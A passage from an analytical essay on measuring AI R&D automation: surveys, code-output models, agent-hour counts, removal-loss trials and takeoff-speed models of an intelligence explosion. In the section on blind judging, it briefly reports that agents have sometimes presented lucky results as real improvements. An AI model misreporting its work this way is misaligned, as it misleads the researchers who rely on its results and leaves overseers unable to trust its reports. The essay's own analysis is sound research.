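Surveys are easier to run, and respondents don't have to stop using AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

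Outside reviewers also had doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the wording, and people's difficulty judging their own productivity.

Between February and April, METR asked 349 technical workers separate questions about how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value). The two can differ greatly when AI makes minor work faster. For example, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic in April that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this kind of work wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

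The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. These answers may still be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

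METR suggests raising the stakes of future surveys by actually taking away some people's AI for a month. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but they might answer differently if the loss were real. A company could also ask its managers what would get finished if a team went away for a month and left its agents running. The managers would also be guessing, but their guesses would at least be about removal loss.

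### Working back from lines of code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In July, Kwa tried to work out how much more research the extra code represented.

Kwa's simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking and discussing results. If AI speeds up only the coding, the uplift is

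U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = ½, U is about 2.8.

The model assumes that code is a moderate substitute for other work, but its estimate of uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a poor substitute or a good one. If it's a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive to give eight times the code. If it's a good substitute, they will have moved time towards coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough. The estimate's stability is partly luck, since it varies least when code output has grown about 7.4 times.

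The quality of the code matters more. Uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, as it may have done in METR's first trial, uplift is only about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write a lot of barely useful code, or write more code because they enjoy using agents. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

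Research also needs compute, so a company's progress speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.83 would make research as a whole 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55), using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Kwa's main model doesn't help to estimate removal loss, because its assumptions fix the loss at 100%. In the model, only people do the work other than coding, and output is zero without that work, however much code the agents write.

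### Counting what agents and people do

Activity records don't rely on people imagining how they would work without AI. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

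People account for 24% of the combined hours worked by people and agents, but that share doesn't measure how much they contribute. Agents can spend hours on a dead end that a person might notice in a minute. Doubling agent hours by adding worthless tasks would cut the human share to 14% without advancing the research. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company had much more compute by then, so AI doesn't account for all of the increase.

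Counting interventions comes closer to measuring what people add. OpenAI found that people had stepped in during over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, although it used an AI classifier to judge success and left out uncertain cases. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, and people stepped in during 33 of those 60. Without the interventions, the agents would have succeeded at somewhere between 27 tasks, if every intervention was essential, and all 60, if none mattered. Removing the interventions could therefore lose from 0% to 55% of the successes, assuming that people never made a good result worse.

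A company could narrow that range on low-risk tasks. When a researcher was about to step in, software could block the intervention half the time and let the agent continue. Comparing the two groups would show what interventions add, but not what people had contributed by choosing the task and writing the instructions.

### The pace of a whole company

METR's autumn study of Anthropic estimated how fast the company's models were improving instead of adding up tasks. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, using internal data and about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

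The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent unreleased models raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

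AI progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models already existed for much of METR's baseline period, so they explain the more recent rise less well. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain that rise. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

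Outsiders can't check that guess because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Redaction had already changed how an earlier estimate looked. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

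A simple calculation from METR's autumn figures gives a result close to the AI Futures Project's speed-up of 1.7 times. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. If the overall factor is 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, AI's contribution becomes 1.2 or 2.4, so the 1.7 is far from precise.

Researchers must have sped up much more than the company as a whole. Cotra reasons that if better software has doubled overall progress, software must be improving two to three times as fast, because training compute also contributes. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding those improvements, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra thinks the figure today may be about ten. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelve. Under Kwa's formula, a 3.5-fold speedup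 in researchers' work is enough to double progress, so estimates of labour uplift depend heavily on the model used to relate labour to progress.

All of these figures measure what AI adds, and METR's headline estimate would be the same whether or not Anthropic's agents could make any progress on their own.

### Indicators that companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Five come from experiments, two from surveys, and the rest from companies' operations, budgets and policies. The table describes five of the 14 that relate to how much a company still depends on people.

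| Indicator | What a company would record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | Hours spent on research itself and on directing or checking AI | A short decision may matter more than a day of checking |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers on each team | Companies may hire more people as AI makes each one more productive |
| Use of compute | Share that runs the company's own agents | More efficient models can do the same work with less |
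| High-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to choices such as launching a training run | Staff may play down the part AI played |
| Permissions | What agents may do without approval | Actual practice may differ from the written rules |

Software could collect the first of these by using AI to classify what is on researchers' screens, if employees accepted being monitored. It would miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem while walking home.

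Capital's share of spending is easier to calculate. It is the cost of research compute divided by all research spending, including wages. At MiniMax, the share was about 75% in 2025, counting only the figures for research compute and staff that Epoch AI took from the company's filings. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for other reasons. A company that spends $75 million on compute and $25 million on researchers has a share of 75%. If it triples its compute spending, the share rises to 90%, even if its researchers do the same work as before.

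The ordinary share also leaves out workers outside the company, although some of the company's spending on compute pays the people who make and run the chips. A broader version, which Chan and colleagues credit to Trammell, counts wages paid anywhere in the supply chain as spending on labour. Suppose a company spends $90 million on compute and $10 million on researchers, and $40 million of the compute spending eventually goes to workers at its suppliers. The ordinary share is 90%, and the broader share is 50%. The broader share is more useful for judging whether the process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere.

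Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such indicators might miss the most important change. If one human task holds back everything else, automating it could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the figures. For example, if a company's staff spent 1% of its research hours choosing projects, automating that task would only reduce the share from 1% to zero. Most of the indicators also describe automation that has already happened. Companies would have to collect the data themselves, and one that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated.

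### Trials that take the people away

One of the 14 indicators could measure removal loss directly. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people with AI, with rules set in advance for what the people may do. If people may only review the AI's work, for example, the result measures only what their review adds. Many of the experiments on research judgement did not test people working with AI.

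A company that ran twenty projects, half of them without people, wouldn't learn much, because research projects vary so widely in output. Suppose the standard deviation of output is half the average. With ten staffed and ten unstaffed projects, the estimate of removal loss would have a margin of error of about 44 percentage points, so a measured loss of 30% would be consistent with no loss. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 190 projects in each group.

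A company can copy agents, which makes a better design possible. It could start each project twice from the same files and instructions, with the usual researchers on one version and only agents on the other. If the results of the two versions have a correlation of 0.8, about 40 pairs would be enough for the same margin of 10 points. The company would have to keep the two versions separate, because agents that could read the staffed version's notes would be getting human help.

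Selection bias could be as serious a problem here as it was for METR. Researchers who care about a project might refuse to leave it to agents, as developers refused to work without AI. The trial would then include mostly routine projects, where people probably add least, and the loss from removing them would look too small. The company could reduce this bias by drawing projects at random from its full research plan and reporting how many its staff refused to hand over.

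### Cutting human hours in steps

These are invented results from a trial that cuts the human work on a project in steps from its usual 40 hours a week.

| Human hours a week | Output | Output added per extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | |
| 2 | 90 | 15 |
| 10 | 97 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.1 |

Most of the human contribution comes from the first two hours, perhaps because people use them to notice that the agents have misunderstood the goal. If a company's trial cut human time from ten hours to two and went no further, output would fall by only 10%. If the company assumed that each remaining hour was worth no more than each of the eight already cut, it would expect to lose about 12% by removing everyone, but the true loss is 40%. So the trial has to include some projects with no human time.

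AI may also improve during the trial, which could hide the effect of cutting people's hours. The company can deal with this by cutting teams' hours on different, randomly chosen dates. Teams with full hours and teams with reduced hours would then be using the same models at any given time.

The last row helps with staffing because it gives the marginal product of the remaining hours, but the results might not last if the company staffed every project this way. Someone who has spent years on a subject can contribute a lot in two hours, but after a year of spending two hours a week on each of 20 projects, they may know much less about any of them.

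### Comparing results blind

When a project has no automatic score, judges should compare the results of a version with human help and a version without it, not knowing which is which. Agents often write in a recognisable way, so an editor or another AI could first put both reports into the same format. The judges should also rerun the main experiments, because agents have sometimes presented lucky results as real improvements.

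Suppose judges prefer the staffed version in 60 of 100 pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so this is only weak evidence that people helped. The result also doesn't show how much they helped. People might have made most projects slightly better, or prevented a few disasters and made no difference to the rest. Preventing those disasters could matter more to the company as a whole, so judges should estimate the value of each result as well as choosing a winner.

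Blind judging gets harder as AI improves, because the judges may not be good enough to recognise the better research. The company could wait to see which results hold up in larger models, but that might take months and would test only the ideas it chose to scale up.

### Dividing the credit

The loss from removing a contributor can't be read as that contributor's share of the credit, but in 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the credit. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

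With only people and AI there are two orders, so if nothing gets done when both are absent, the people's share is

½ × Y(H, 0) + ½ × (Y(H, A) − Y(0, A)).

Suppose people alone would make 20 units of progress, AI alone 60, and both together 100. People add 20 if counted first and 40 if counted second, so their Shapley value is the average, 30. AI adds 60 or 80, so its value is 70. The two values always add up to the total, unlike the losses from removing each group, which are 40% for people and 80% for AI.

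Shapley values are useful for describing who contributed what, but they're a poor test of full automation. Suppose AI improves until it makes 100 units with or without people, while people alone would still make 20. People's Shapley value is then 10, although removing them wouldn't reduce output. They get credit for what they could have done without AI. Shapley values can also understate people's importance. If nothing gets done unless people, AI, chips and electricity are all present, each gets a quarter of the credit, even though removing any one of them would stop all the work.

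A company would also have trouble measuring what people could do without AI, for the same reason that METR's second trial ran into difficulty.

### From projects to a whole company

Project trials don't measure what people do for the company as a whole. Suppose agents working alone achieve 90% as much on each project as agents with people. The people also choose which projects to run, and a set of projects chosen by agents would be worth only 70% as much. Without people, the company would achieve 0.9 × 0.7, or 63% of its old output. Its removal loss would be 37%, but the project trial would show only 10%. Applying Cotra's 25% threshold to the trial result, we would wrongly conclude that the company had fully automated its research.

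The company could test both contributions together by giving agents 5% of its research compute for a year and letting them decide how to use it. A group with human staff would get another 5% and the same broad aim. This test would come much closer to removing everyone. With only one group on each side, though, luck could decide the result, so it would be better to divide each share among several smaller groups.

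The company could limit the help that agents get from people elsewhere by giving the agents only the tools and results that existed when the trial began, though they would then also miss improvements made by other agents. The agents would never face failures that occur only in flagship training runs, because 5% of the compute isn't enough for such a run. To test them on these failures, the company could replay records of past ones and ask the agents what to do at each point, without telling them how people had solved the problem. The company would learn whether AI could have handled these past failures, but the next one may not be much like them.

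## Does a sharp threshold exist

A company that measures its removal loss at 25%, with a margin of error of 10 points, can't tell whether it has passed Cotra's threshold. A bigger trial would narrow the margin, but nobody would learn from it whether anything important happens at 25%. People who ask whether full automation has a sharp threshold may be asking any of three things:

- Does the term have a sharp edge, so that every company is clearly on one side of it?
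- Does the pace of progress jump when people stop contributing?
- Could anyone tell at the time?

Whether a threshold is sharply defined is a separate question from whether the change it marks is sudden or easy to date. The law sets a precise threshold at a person's eighteenth birthday, though little about the person changes that day. An economy can turn downwards suddenly, yet economists often don't agree on the date until months later.

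### The last person to leave

Cotra sets a numerical threshold, but a company with a removal loss of 24% is hardly different from one with 26%. The thresholds for adequacy and supremacy are less arbitrary, since adequacy depends on whether AI working alone makes any progress, and supremacy on whether a company gains anything from having people. In everyday usage, full automation means that nobody is left, which seems the sharpest threshold.

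The everyday definition of full automation, that no human researchers are left, is hard to use in practice because it depends on one person. Suppose a laboratory with 1,024 researchers halves its staff every six months. After five years it has one researcher left and has cut 99.9% of its human labour. The first halving saved 512 salaries, and replacing the last researcher would save one. That researcher probably does the most unusual work in the laboratory, so automating it could cost more than the company would ever get back. The laboratory might sensibly keep this person for another ten years, during which its research would not count as fully automated, so anyone forecasting the date of full automation would have to forecast when that one job ends.

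This argument is based only on wages, so it is weaker if other work has to wait for the last researcher. If the laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research compute, and its agents stop for an hour a day to wait for the researcher's reply, the idle chips cost over $400 million a year. Avoiding that cost would justify automating even a very unusual job.

### Why the pace might jump

The case for a jump starts from Amdahl's law. As long as people do any necessary part of the research, their speed limits how fast the whole process can go. That limit disappears when AI takes over the last such part.

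Better software gives the company more and better AI researchers, but further gains also get harder to find, so each improvement may lead to a larger or smaller one. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) express this balance as r, the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. They illustrate this with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion. More people grew more food and also thought of better ways to farm, so the doublings came faster.

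For AI, if the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the quality of the software, each doubling of that quality after full automation takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take five years when r is 1, just over three years when r is 1.2, and more than twelve years when r is 0.8.

The evidence puts r close to 1. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) and 1.4 for training image classifiers. For AI software today, they cite a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited compute. They give about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, and about 90% if AI also designs better chips and robots build more of them, because the r values of the separate loops add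 up. These odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Eventually, r would fall below 1 as technology approached physical limits.

Davidson and colleagues treat the suddenness of the change, the initial speed-up and the later acceleration as separate matters. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 11% less time than the last, so a company could accelerate for years without a sudden jump in any one month. Another company might speed up greatly on the day its AI took over the last task, and then slow down because its r was below 1.

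### How compute smooths the curve

People aren't the only thing that limits research. Experiments need chips and take time, so a company without people would still have a maximum speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is compute and L is the thinking that people and AI do, both set to 1 today. ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much thinking the company adds. Studies of other industries put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies a maximum of roughly 2 to 100 times today's speed. The maximum is about 6 times today's speed if ρ is −0.4, a figure for American manufacturing, about 30 times if ρ is −0.2, and about 1,000 times if ρ is −0.1.

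The table shows how fast research as a whole would go, according to Amdahl's law, if the automated work ran at these maximums.

| Maximum speed of automated work | 90% automated | 95% | 99% | 100% | Effect of the last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 4 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6 | 5% faster |
| 30 times | 7.7 | 12 | 23 | 30 | 29% faster |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 20 | 91 | 1,000 | 11 times as fast |
| No limit | 10 | 20 | 100 | No limit | No limit |

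If compute limits automated work to 30 times its old speed, most of the speed-up arrives before the last human task is automated. With 99% of the work automated, research already runs at about 23 times its old pace. The last 1% may not take long to automate, because at that pace a problem that would once have taken two years of research takes about a month.

Forethought thinks the true maximum is probably above 30. Estimates from manufacturing count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee rather than its median one. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the number of experiments close in size to the largest models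 fell. Progress in algorithms did not slow down, which is evidence against the objection that only those large experiments count.

Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. It says the exact value matters little until the amount of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold, but the value seems to matter sooner than that. With 1,000 times as much thinking, the formula gives a 10-fold speedup if ρ is −0.2 and a 32-fold speedup if ρ is 0. Forethought puts the chance of a very large software explosion, equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute within a year on the same hardware, at only 10–40%.

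Extra researchers can also get in each other's way. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one change before they can plan the next. In AI research, some experiments likewise have to wait for others, and a million agents are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly methods of dividing and combining the work improve:

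- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, an explosion goes ahead as the usual models predict.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, it still happens, but later.
- If they only keep up with ordinary growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell does expect one jump. Agents can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly, so replacing human teams with agents could greatly increase how many researchers can usefully work at once. Progress might therefore jump at the changeover and then settle down.

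### Slow and fast companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland test beliefs about compute by comparing three imaginary companies that have the same total compute.

| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | One week | 800 | All at the level of today's median researcher |
| NormalCorp | One year | 4,000 | Today's mixture |
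| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If so, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster has to explain why more thinking stops helping at about the amount companies have now.

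A shortage of compute could explain it. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but extra water on the same land adds little. In the formula above, with ρ at −0.4, a company would be about 26 times slower with a hundredth of today's thinking, but only about 4 times faster with a hundred times as much. With ρ at 0, it would be ten times slower or ten times faster. The sceptic therefore assumes that today's companies already have about as much thinking as their chips can use, whereas Greenblatt and Lifland assume that cleverer people or AI could get far more out of the same chips.

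They doubt that companies happen to be at the point where extra thinking stops helping, because researchers have kept making progress since 2012 while the compute used in machine-learning research grew by a factor of more than ten million. That progress is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody has seen what extra thinking achieves when compute is fixed. Dwarkesh Patel similarly objects in *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, that many researchers were trying to make models reason in 2022, but the methods worked only after far more compute became available. Greenblatt replies that researchers with better intuition and fewer bugs would have succeeded sooner, but he accepts that plentiful compute makes up for a lot of mistakes.

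Even a 20-fold difference could develop gradually, with NormalCorp turning into AutomatedCorp over several years as its AI took on one task after another.

### Acceleration before the last step

Epoch AI notes that the feedback can begin before full automation. It can also continue without the human share of the work reaching zero, provided that share keeps shrinking. If people do 5% of the work, then 2.5%, then 1.25%, the maximum speedup rises from 20 times to 40 and then 80, so this limit might never hold the company back.

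Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, similarly find that in a model of the whole economy, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated quickly enough. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity, the point where growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. Even in that simulation, the singularity comes years after software research crosses the threshold.

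Companies' priorities also make a gradual change more likely. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, an essay from 2025, observes that every serious competitor is constantly working on automating AI research. A company that automates each task as soon as it can has no large backlog to automate at once. Other occupations get less attention, so AI may transform them more abruptly.

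Gradual change can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is dangerously steep. In the 2023 model it discusses, AI goes from 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. Greenblatt expects four or five years' worth of AI progress in the year after AI matches the top human experts at AI research. For comparison, training compute grew roughly a thousandfold in the six years from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos, and automated researchers would have to replace most of that growth with better methods. Yet five years of progress in one is only five times the earlier pace on average, well within the limits that sceptics of a jump describe.

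In the CSET workshop's expanding-pie model, new human tasks keep appearing as the research advances, which would blur the threshold further. A company could cross Cotra's threshold three times if its removal loss fell to 20%, rose to 40% when a new kind of model required skills that its AI lacked, and then fell again.

### When each side is right

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software could improve explosively on a fixed supply of chips. In their model, the quality of algorithms, Q, improves at the rate

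dQ/dt = constant × Q^φ × F^λ.

F is research effort, which combines compute and thinking. The parameter φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If thinking can substitute well for compute, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which is the same condition as r > 1. If the two are complements, fixed compute caps F, and an explosion requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

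Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure how easily thinking can substitute for compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they used total compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a company could run, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes them nearly perfect complements. It isn't possible to tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on everything other than final training runs as on those runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but both results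 could be wrong if it changed much over time.

Supporters and opponents of a sharp threshold disagree about whether research would suddenly speed up at full automation. It would if the last tasks done by people were still holding up other work, AI took over those tasks within a short time, and research could go much faster without the delay. There would be no jump if compute or coordination already limited research to nearly the same speed, or if the human share of the work shrank steadily. Whether progress then keeps accelerating is a separate question, which depends on whether r stays above 1 after accounting for those limits.

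Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. Researchers could also vary the compute while keeping the number of agents fixed.

### Whether anyone could tell at the time

A threshold can be precisely defined but impossible to date. If removal loss falls by one point a month and a company can measure it to within 10 points, then for about 20 months the company won't be able to tell which side of 25% it is on. A large jump in speed would be easier to see. METR's 95% interval for the recent acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so a further 29% speedup from automating the last human task could easily go unnoticed, though at least the company itself would notice an 11-fold jump.

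Outsiders might learn of full automation long after it happens. CSET calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise. In 2023 Davidson recommended that companies watch for early signs by tracking the pace of software progress, testing AI on hard research tasks, and measuring how much AI helps their employees. These signs could reveal acceleration while people were still involved in the research, so people could act without identifying the last step to full automation.

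### Alternatives to a single threshold

A company or forecaster could report several milestones, such as adequacy, parity and supremacy, to show how far automation had gone. This would be less convenient than a single date. Each milestone also has its own measurement problems, and a company could publicise whichever one made it look best.

A profile across tasks, such as Epoch AI's ratings, gives more detail than a single threshold. It can show that AI writes code almost alone while people still choose the experiments. But the ratings don't establish how automated AI R&D is as a whole. Epoch AI acknowledges that this would first require knowing which tasks matter for an intelligence explosion.

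The most direct alternative is to state a removal loss with its boundary and time span. For example, a company might report that losing all its researchers and engineers for a year, with its chips and suppliers unchanged, would reduce its progress on a named measure by 15%, with a range of 5% to 25%. Anyone could then apply their own threshold. The figure would be expensive to obtain and soon out of date, because the company's AI would keep improving during the year of measurement. It also wouldn't show which human tasks caused the loss, or whether progress would accelerate once AI could do them.
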